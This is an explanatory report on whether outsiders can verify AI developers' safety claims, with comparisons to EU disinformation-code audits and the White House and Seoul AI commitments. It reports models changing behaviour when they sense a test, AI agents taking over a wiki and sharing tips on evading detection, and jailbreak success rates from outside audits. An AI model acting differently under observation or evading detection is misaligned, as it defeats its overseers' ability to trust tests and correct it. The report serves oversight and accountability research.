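# Researcher data access and the checking of AI developers' safety claims

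## What is an AI safety claim, and who could check it?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also publish safety claims, which are public statements about a model's risks, the safeguards around it, or the company's own safety practices. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its makers did not intend) at "low". Anthropic's statement that employees have an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its safety commitments is also a safety claim.

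Most of these claims appear in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a policy, written in advance, that names the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have all published one, according to the *Updates* page of METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. A system card comes out with a new model and describes how that model did in the company's tests. A risk report covers the company's models together, including some it has not released. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). System cards and risk reports are self-reports, in which the company describes its own conduct and test results.

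A risk report is more an argument than a table of scores. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and claim 7 is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. This structure lets a critic challenge one claim and see what else depends on it. The wording is less helpful, because the headline claims use words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" and give no figures.

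### Four kinds of claim

Many safety claims describe how a model behaves in tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5, from September, was 36%. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting as a yes. The result matters because if a model behaves well only when it notices a test, its other test results are less informative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic left out the more useful quantity, which is how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour and in which direction. Outsiders cannot easily measure this because ordinary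 customers cannot read the model's internal states.

Claims about deployment concern what happens once people use the model. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report on groups that had abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company used its own records to try to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm the groups did with AI than they would have done without it. Deployment claims are easy to confuse with test results. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic put the model's mental-health results level with those of Opus 5, but those results came from the company's evaluations. They don't measure how people in distress fare after talking to Claude, which would require usage records or information from the users themselves.

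Another kind of safety claim is about safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from misusing a capable model. Often the safeguard is a classifier, a second program that reads the conversation and blocks certain subjects. These claims need their own category because the same model can be released with different safeguards. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two names cover one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a trick that gets a user past the safeguards). The strength of that claim depends on how thorough the search was.

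The remaining claims are about the company's internal conduct. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals with progress notes, an entry dated April 2, 2026 records that staff finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve the safeguards, and sent it to leadership. Outsiders cannot check this, though there is no particular reason to doubt it. The company also redacted some information from the roadmap before publishing it. Only full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, receive the full text.

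Conduct claims also appear in documents meant to describe a model. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reported that its own measurements showed no sign that AI had lastingly doubled the speed of its development work. A reader would learn very little about whether this is true by running Opus 5.5, because it depends on how fast the company's research is moving.

### The possible checkers

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its reports, usually by agreement with the developer. Evaluators include non-profits and paid auditors. Academics, regulators and journalists can also check claims, but on different terms.

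| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | Themselves, for public models; the company or a regulator, for non-public data | Universities and research funders | Readers of their published work |
| Non-profit evaluators | The company, by agreement | Mostly outside funders | The company first, then the public |
| Paid auditors | The company | The company | The company; no standard yet settles what the public gets |
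| Regulators | The law | Taxpayers, or supervised firms through fees | Government, and the public where the law provides |
| Journalists | Themselves and their editors | Their outlets | Their readers |

Academics and journalists can start checking without a developer's permission. Researchers need no special access to attack a public-facing system and look for failures, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy. But the agency added that a company may sue them for breach of contract or copyright, or for getting around its terms of service. Outsiders can sometimes also uncover incidents that a company hasn't disclosed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described how researchers found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an episode in which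 its AI agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to share tips on evading detection. Presumably this was easier to discover because the evidence was on a website that OpenAI didn't own.

Non-profit evaluators get more access, on terms the company has agreed to. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement, using an API (a connection that lets programs send inputs to a model and receive its outputs) and some information Anthropic supplied. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR does not depend on fees for that work. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months.

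Evaluators can also have ties to developers that aren't financial. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered the title's question with a flat no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants.

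A paid auditor is tied to the developer by its contract. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside the company, with each firm expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic funds the work directly while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the requirements for an evaluator, and defines it as holding no equity and avoiding financial or operational dependence. Accenture is large enough that it could probably survive losing one client, but it is harder to know whether the team working inside Anthropic would feel as independent.

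A company chooses its evaluators but not its regulator. But a government body that tests models is not always acting as a regulator. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the Mythos 5.2 card section by section, including tests by METR and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Readers of the card therefore see the government's findings in the company's own document.

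### Transparency, access and verification

Transparency, access and verification can each exist without the other two, though discussions of AI oversight often conflate them. Transparency means that the company publishes information. Access means that an outsider examines models, data or records that are not public. Verification means that an outsider confirms or refutes a claim.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was transparent, but it rated a risk from the models "very low", and the company has since changed that rating to "low". The change came after Anthropic disclosed that 133 million chats with contractors had run without its biological filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". On these platforms, paid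 contractors converse with models and judge the answers. The gap had lasted eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers of the February report could not have caught the mistake from the text, because it left out the platforms and Anthropic controlled the records that would have shown the gap.

Giving evaluators access to internal data may not settle a safety claim or let the public check it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so the public could not retrace their conclusions. METR was also left uncertain, because much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that a particular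 risk was very low but judged the evidence in the company's report inadequate to establish this. Readers who have only the published evidence cannot tell when a poorly supported claim is nevertheless right.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that transparency alone cannot close this gap, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose frontier AI auditing, in which a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information verifies developers' safety and security claims and judges the company's practices against relevant standards. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides, while at the top level the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, technically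 or organisationally, and the lowest matches the best of current practice.

A serious objection to auditing safety claims is that the claims may not be ready for it. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. The numbered claims in Anthropic's risk report add some structure, but a claim that harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" is hard to prove wrong. Mowshowitz raised a similar problem in biology when he agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but asked what score would have crossed it. More data will not let researchers verify a claim if nobody has specified what result would confirm it.

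### Invitation and legal right

Companies have voluntarily given evaluators much of the access they have today. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access and the right to publish their findings free of the company's editorial control, as Nolan reported. By October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A power to redact is narrower than editorial control, but heavy redaction may limit what readers learn almost as much. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

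A company can usually withdraw the access it offers. Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

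Amodei's own comparison was with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, had already recommended the New York Federal Reserve's teams inside the city's major banks as a model, in comments that NTIA cited in 2024. The comparison is good, but it counts against the voluntary version, because a bank cannot make the Federal Reserve's teams leave.

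Under a legal right of access, the outsider applies, the company has to respond, and a refusal needs grounds in law. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 created such a right for the largest online platforms and search engines, under which a national regulator can approve researchers to receive non-public data. The right remains in force if a company changes its chief executive or objects to an embarrassing finding. But access may be slow or cover the wrong data, and a law about platforms does not clearly apply to the internal work of an AI laboratory.

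The case for any such right assumes that outsiders cannot check some safety claims without access to data the company holds, and that assumption needs testing. Some claims don't require that access, since anyone with an account can rerun a test on a released model if the company has described the test well enough. But outsiders cannot query Model 2, the unreleased system that Anthropic described in August as more capable than Mythos 5, unless the company lets them. And if Cotra is right about the state of the science, nobody can check some claims yet, including Anthropic's own staff.

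## Why were companies' reports under voluntary codes hard to verify?

Online platforms published self-reports years before AI developers did, and outsiders have graded the platforms' reports several times. The longest record is for the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a voluntary code in which technology companies promised to limit the spread of deliberately false or misleading content. AI companies signed similar commitments in 2023 and 2024, and the researchers who tried to score them had much the same problems as those who graded the platforms' reports.

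### The EU's disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the first version of the Code in October 2018. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. Platforms and advertising associations had drafted the 15 commitments themselves, and each company chose which ones applied to its services. The commitments covered areas such as political advertising, fake accounts and data for researchers. Signatories had to report on their own progress every year. They also promised to select an outside organisation to review the reports, but never managed to engage one.

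The companies' reports contained plenty of numbers, but these were hard to use. Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, and Twitter reported challenging about 126 million accounts between January and August of that year. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) lists these figures among the Code's achievements, but notes that they were worldwide totals, so the Commission's staff could not tell how much of the activity concerned the EU. When companies did give European figures, they tended to give one total for the whole EU, and the national media regulators complained that this made it difficult to judge the Code's effect in each country. Increases are also hard to interpret, because if Facebook disables more fake accounts than last year, it may be catching more of them or people may be making more.

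The companies supplied no data on whether tools such as warning labels made people more likely to read trustworthy sources. Commission staff concluded that independent monitoring would require raw data from the platforms, delivered on time and in a standard form.

The 2022 revision asked for much more detail. It had 44 commitments, split into 128 measures. Companies had to fill in a common template with written answers and, for many measures, figures for each EU country. The largest platforms had to do this every six months.

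Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, examined the first round of these reports, which Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023. The reports ran to 859 pages. For every measure, two coders independently noted whether the company had left out information or figures that the Code asked for, and graded it 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). The lead authors settled disagreements. Figures counted as missing if the company's method was unsuitable for producing them.

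| Company | Average grade | Measures with missing or unsuitable figures | Measures with missing written information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 53% | 44% |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 50% | 43% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 65% | 52% |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 59% | 54% |
| Twitter | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| All five | 1.9 | 64% | 55% |

Twitter lowered the totals, but even without it, 58% of the relevant measures lacked at least some figures. The section on helping researchers had the lowest average grade, at 1.6. In the section on fake accounts and other manipulation, 94% of measures had missing or unsuitable figures, often because the company gave no national breakdown. Political advertising had the highest grade, at 2.2, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of that section, saying they banned political ads. Mündges and Park did not test whether the companies enforced those bans.

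These grades measure how completely a company filled in the template. A company could in principle get a 3 for a thorough answer that was untrue. Mündges and Park distinguish completeness from accuracy, and write that an outsider needs expertise, time and access to data to confirm that an answer is accurate.

Botan and Meyer (2025), in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, also tried to confirm some of the claims. They led the study for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. It covered eight commitments and seven services from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok in the first half of 2024. Two reviewers assessed each service using a checklist. They checked, for example, whether the company had given the reach of its media-literacy campaigns in the reviewer's own country, and whether they could find any evidence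 of what the company had reported. The reviewers could confirm some claims from outside sources, but many came without checkable data. Meta gave little or no country-level data on how users engaged with its programmes, and Microsoft named partnerships without giving figures on how many people they reached.

The study also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries about how well the companies' efforts worked, and their answers did not always match the reviewers' ratings. The reviewers rated TikTok's reporting on data access "high" because the company had documented the application process and published uptake by country, but the experts rated its support for research "poor". The reviewers rated Meta's reporting on data access "partial", while the experts rated its support for research "excellent". The experts all had links to EDMO, and some would benefit from the money and data they wanted platforms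 to provide, so their view is not neutral. Still, it seems that a well-documented programme can be of little use to the researchers it is meant for.

The Code has since gained some legal weight. In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), effective July 1, 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but independent auditors must now check each year whether the largest services keep the commitments they signed. The Commission also uses the Code as a benchmark when it judges whether those services are reducing systemic risks, which under the DSA include harm to elections and public debate. The first reports under this arrangement cover the second half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026).

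### Two cases of access by permission

Some researchers got data directly from a platform instead of relying on its reports. In April 2018 Facebook began a partnership with Social Science One, a group of 83 academic researchers. The resulting dataset covered 38 million web links that people had shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019, according to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research*. To protect privacy, it contained only totals, not records of individual users.

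In August 2021 Facebook released a public report on its most popular posts. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* recounts that Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the report with the dataset Facebook had given researchers and noticed that the two did not match. The dataset had left out about half of Facebook's US users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reports that it included only people who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their political leanings. By then researchers had used the data in many studies of misinformation. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to a published paper warning that its results applied only to the half of US users whom Facebook had given a political score.

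Facebook blamed a technical error, which is probably true, since Facebook itself published the report that exposed the gap. But even an honest error was hard for the academics to detect, because they had no count of their own to compare with Facebook's totals. Giglietto caught the mistake only because Facebook happened to publish a second set of figures.

The dataset had another flaw that took longer to discover. It included only links with at least 100 public shares, so a change in how Facebook ranked posts could change how many links qualified. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* compares monthly volumes in 46 countries from 2017 to 2021 and reports nearly identical curves in countries that had little in common. It attributes the similarity to Facebook's ranking changes. A researcher who didn't know about those changes could easily have mistaken the curves for a trend in public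 opinion.

The second case had much better safeguards. For the 2020 US election, Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked with outside academics on experiments with consenting Facebook and Instagram users. The academics chose the research questions and had the final say over the writing. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Meta paid for the study, but its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says it did not pay the outside researchers.

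Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin followed the project for three years as an independent observer and attended more than 500 hours of meetings. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said he considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. The academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen, but never had the raw user data on their own computers. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, a team asked for data on which users were connected to each other, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was already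 using such data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

A larger dispute broke out over one of the first papers, published in *Science* by Guess and colleagues. They gave a random group of Facebook users a reverse-chronological feed between September 24 and December 23, 2020, and compared it with the normal feed, which an algorithm sorts. They reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. The result favored Meta because it suggested that the algorithm was protecting users from misinformation.

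But Meta had changed the algorithm during the experiment. After the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, and the paper did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% in the period when the measures could have had an effect, and concluded that the measures may explain a considerable part of the 40.9%. *Science* ran an editorial warning that the measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

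The 24% figure is rough. Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy content differently from Guess and colleagues, and the two periods only partly overlap. Bagchi and colleagues also had to use the link-sharing dataset, which omits links with fewer than 100 shares. If the emergency measures kept some untrustworthy links below that threshold, the fall would have looked steeper than it was. So the best available check on a study Facebook had approved depended on another Facebook dataset, which the company has not updated since 2022.

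Nobody has shown that the figures from Guess and colleagues were wrong. The figures described the feed that Meta was running during those weeks, and Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But readers had no log of changes to the algorithm, so they could not know how unusual those weeks were. Guess and colleagues had registered their experiment in advance, as academics often do so that they cannot quietly alter it, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. The public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 measures applied.

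### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their own models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who steals them can run the model. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

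Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to determine from public documents whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for material each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and then the whole team discussed the disagreements.

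The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. This gap may partly reflect how much the companies publish, since a large developer with a safety team and a research blog leaves more documents to find.

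Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. The paper also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. The commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%, which is surprisingly low because companies that offer such rewards have good reason to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

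A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and some security information is better kept private. But each of the three indicators for weight security was met by at least one company, though none met all three, so it must be possible to publish something useful without helping thieves.

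The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies began signing at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more ambitious. Twenty companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish safety frameworks. This last promise was unusually easy to check, because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty companies had not, including all three Chinese signatories.

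The frameworks that did appear are harder to hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria for how well a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of each of its competitors would score 54%. These scores can't be compared with the 53% from the White House study, because Stelling and colleagues assessed the quality of the policies, while Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept their word. Both groups complained that the commitments were vague. Stelling and colleagues found those in the frameworks too vague to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept them.

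A company may not follow its safety framework, even if the framework is good. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often cannot tell, and proposes that companies hire reviewers to check. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews, and a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also mentioned them. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are related, but they mostly assess whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions.

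### How self-reports resist checking

Vague wording in the commitments made companies' reports hard to verify. One White House commitment has companies "protecting children", with no indication of what would count. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any reasonable step in the right direction, which was probably the only consistent way to score such a promise, but companies could therefore earn points with fairly little effort. Even with written criteria, the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 pairs, partly because of the wording.

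It was also unclear which models the White House promises covered. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model then available. Taken literally, it would have required nothing of a signatory whose models never surpassed those. When more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Companies also choose what to count and what to divide it by. TikTok reported under the disinformation code that fake accounts amounted to 0.0067% of its monthly active users, while Meta's figure was around 5%. Mündges and Park called TikTok's number implausibly low but could not test it. Microsoft had to report the use of fake followers on LinkedIn, and it counted the fake accounts that had followed somebody. One fake account can follow a thousand people, so this almost certainly understates the problem.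 Outsiders can see that the method is poor, but they can't calculate the right number without LinkedIn's records.

Scores given by outsiders can have the same weakness. The highest score in the White House study was 92%, for labelling AI-made audio and images, but many companies got full marks because they did not make such models. The average among the eight that did was 84%.

Frontier developers make similar choices when they report test results. To measure how often Claude Mythos 5.2 acted on a belief that it was being tested, Anthropic chose which audits to run and which score counted as a yes. The result was 43%, but a different set of audits might have given a very different percentage. These choices are necessary and not improper, but comparing the figure with another developer's would be risky unless both had made the same choices.

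*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* extends this concern to academic research, arguing that when scholars rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories, nobody else can properly replicate their findings. An academic's name on a study may therefore make a company's measurement look more independent than it is.

Companies also decide what to release and when. All 16 White House signatories published information about what their models can do, which also helps to sell them, but only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. Under the disinformation code, Google listed Google Trends as the public real-time data source for studying YouTube. Trends shows what people search for, but disinformation researchers would rather know which videos YouTube recommends and which it removes.

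The order of publication can matter as much as the content. The Meta election project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experimental ones first. They had also told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. Wagner pointed out that there were innocent reasons for the choice, because experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them. When the papers came out, news outlets ran headlines suggesting that Facebook might not have ruined politics after all. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, cited the papers as part of a growing body of research that found little evidence of serious harm from the platforms' key features alone. Wagner and the editors of *Science* thought he had gone too far.

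Information can also be missing because nobody at the company thought of it. Anthropic gave this explanation for leaving contractor platforms out of its February 2026 risk report. An outside reader cannot tell such an oversight from a deliberate omission.

The voluntary codes had almost no penalties that might have pushed companies to do better. Under the 2018 Code, the only sanction was expulsion, which required signatories to act against a fellow signatory and would have hurt only a company that cared about its reputation. Twitter's case showed that a bad report could have little consequence. Its 2023 report had gaps under every measure and left whole sections empty, and the company left the Code in May of that year.

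The other platforms stayed but committed to less. In January 2025, shortly before the Code was brought under the DSA, the Commission published updated lists of each platform's commitments. The platforms had cut their commitments by 31% since 2022, according to Democracy Reporting International's *DRI Statement on Platforms Reducing Commitments Ahead of Strengthened Code of Conduct*. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) reports that Google Search, YouTube and LinkedIn dropped the chapter on fact-checking but remained signatories. (EFCSN is a European network of fact-checkers, some of whom the platforms pay, so it has an interest in the matter.) TikTok kept the chapter but made its commitments conditional on other platforms signing up. An EU official told reporters that if Meta wanted to withdraw, "we cannot force them to stay", according to Digital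 Journal.

The timing suggests that companies promised less once breaking a promise could have legal consequences. Politics may also have played a part, because Mark Zuckerberg was attacking EU rules as censorship that same month. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, a platform that rejects part of the Code now has to show that its own measures reduce the risks at least as well. If legal consequences do shrink voluntary promises, a regulator who wants commitments that are both broad and enforceable will probably have to write some of them into law.

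### Unverifiable claims and false ones

Little in this record shows that companies lied. Meta wrote of its fact-checking labels that "we know this program is working" and offered little evidence, though the labels may well work. TikTok's figure for fake accounts is probably wrong, but a narrow definition could explain it. The Facebook dataset is the clearest case here of false information, and the company admitted the mistake. Mündges and Park did find claims that earlier research had contradicted, for example on enforcing bans on political advertising, so outright false statements are a real concern. It is hard to say how common they are, because outsiders lack the data to tell true claims from false ones.

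So a poor score for verifiability should make readers less certain, but not lead them to assume the worst. If a company publishes nothing about how it protects its model weights, its security might be excellent or very poor, and a regulator would need to know which before deciding whether to trust the company.

Voluntary codes have also brought improvements. Before the 2019 European elections, the main platforms introduced labels and public archives for political ads in the EU for the first time. Facebook reported about 444,000 political ads from March to September 2019, with total spending of about €31.5 million. The archives had gaps, but researchers could search them. The Commission's staff were quite critical of the Code but still called it significant progress over the previous situation.

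The common template of 2022 also helped by making companies' figures easier to compare. TikTok's 0.0067% looks suspicious mainly because Meta provided a comparable figure, and critics would have had much less to work with if only one company had reported. Similarly, the safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit may be vague, but they gave Stelling and colleagues something to score. Voluntary codes are quick to set up and can cover companies in several countries, while legislation takes years and may lock in the wrong requirements.

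We cannot tell from these studies how much the codes changed what companies did. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without making any commitments to the White House. Wang and colleagues suggest an easy remedy: each company would publish a report six months after signing, listing what it has done for each commitment and, ideally, which of those things it would not have done otherwise. They also want the commitments themselves to specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. That would have prevented many of the scorers' disagreements, though somebody would still have to check that the evidence was real.

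## What must a researcher see to test a safety claim?

What a researcher needs to see depends on the claim. Anyone can check whether a chatbot refuses requests for self-harm advice by asking it for some. But a researcher could query a model for years without learning whether the company followed its own procedure before releasing it. The claims in this table run roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

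| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Who can get the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The product refuses harmful requests, or answers accurately | Public model outputs, and a record of which model gave them | Anyone, though only the company knows for certain which model answered |
| The safeguards withstand attack | Public outputs; the filters' scores and thresholds; incident logs | Anyone can attack; the rest needs the company's consent |
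| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Versions without safeguards; further training of the model; training data | Evaluators the company admits, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Good behaviour in tests carries over to real use | Reasoning traces; internals; usage records | Mostly the company and evaluators it admits |
| Harm to users is rare, or falling | A labelled sample of usage records; incident logs | The company; in part, researchers to whom users donate their chats |
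| The company follows its own safety policy | Internal documents; decision and incident logs; staff interviews | The company and auditors it admits |

A version without safeguards has its filters switched off and often lacks the training to refuse. If the ordinary version refuses a question about a pathogen, a tester can't tell whether the model could answer it. Reasoning traces are the notes a model writes while working through a problem. Internals include the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while processing an input. Training data is indirect evidence of ability, since a model trained on thousands of virology papers can probably answer some virology questions.

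### Checks that need no permission

Outsiders can test a chatbot's visible behaviour with an ordinary account. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, attacked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI without special access. They held conversations of several turns in English and French, trying to extract six kinds of harmful content named in a Canadian bill. Of their 420 attacks, 145 produced the harmful content in full. Through the API, attacks succeeded in 62% of runs against Gemini and 2% against Haiku, a small Claude model.

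Tests like these are better at refuting a claim than at confirming one. If a company claimed that its chatbot never helps with self-harm, a single successful attack would disprove it. But the 2% for Haiku comes from one success in 60 runs, so the true rate for those attacks could plausibly be as high as 9%, and a cleverer attacker might succeed more often.

Outsiders may not know which model they are testing. Steel and colleagues got harmful content from ChatGPT in 62% of runs through the API and 38% through the consumer app. They could not tell whether extra safeguards in the app or a difference in models caused the gap, because the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API, and sometimes a stronger one. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged a request as work on developing advanced AI, it at first switched to a less capable model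 without showing the user. Anthropic made the switch visible after researchers complained. Before that, a tester whose prompts looked like AI development could have published results for the wrong model.

A much larger test ran before the US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers 151,872 answers from seven AI services about candidates in 63 close races. The non-profit commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to collect them. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The share of wrong or outdated answers was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

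NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API). That is plausible, since Proof News had earlier reported that Anthropic and Meta did not apply their chatbots' election safeguards to their APIs. But the non-profit said it got comparable results on the web version. If so, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Anthropic could presumably settle this by checking which safeguards were active in each run, which no one outside the company can do.

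Testing the right interface would still have left doubts. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu) reported that chatbots may answer the same question differently for different people, so a few test accounts may not represent what the public sees. Results also depend on what counts as a bad answer. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described another study, in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That is more than double the 13.9%, perhaps because that study counted incomplete answers as failures.

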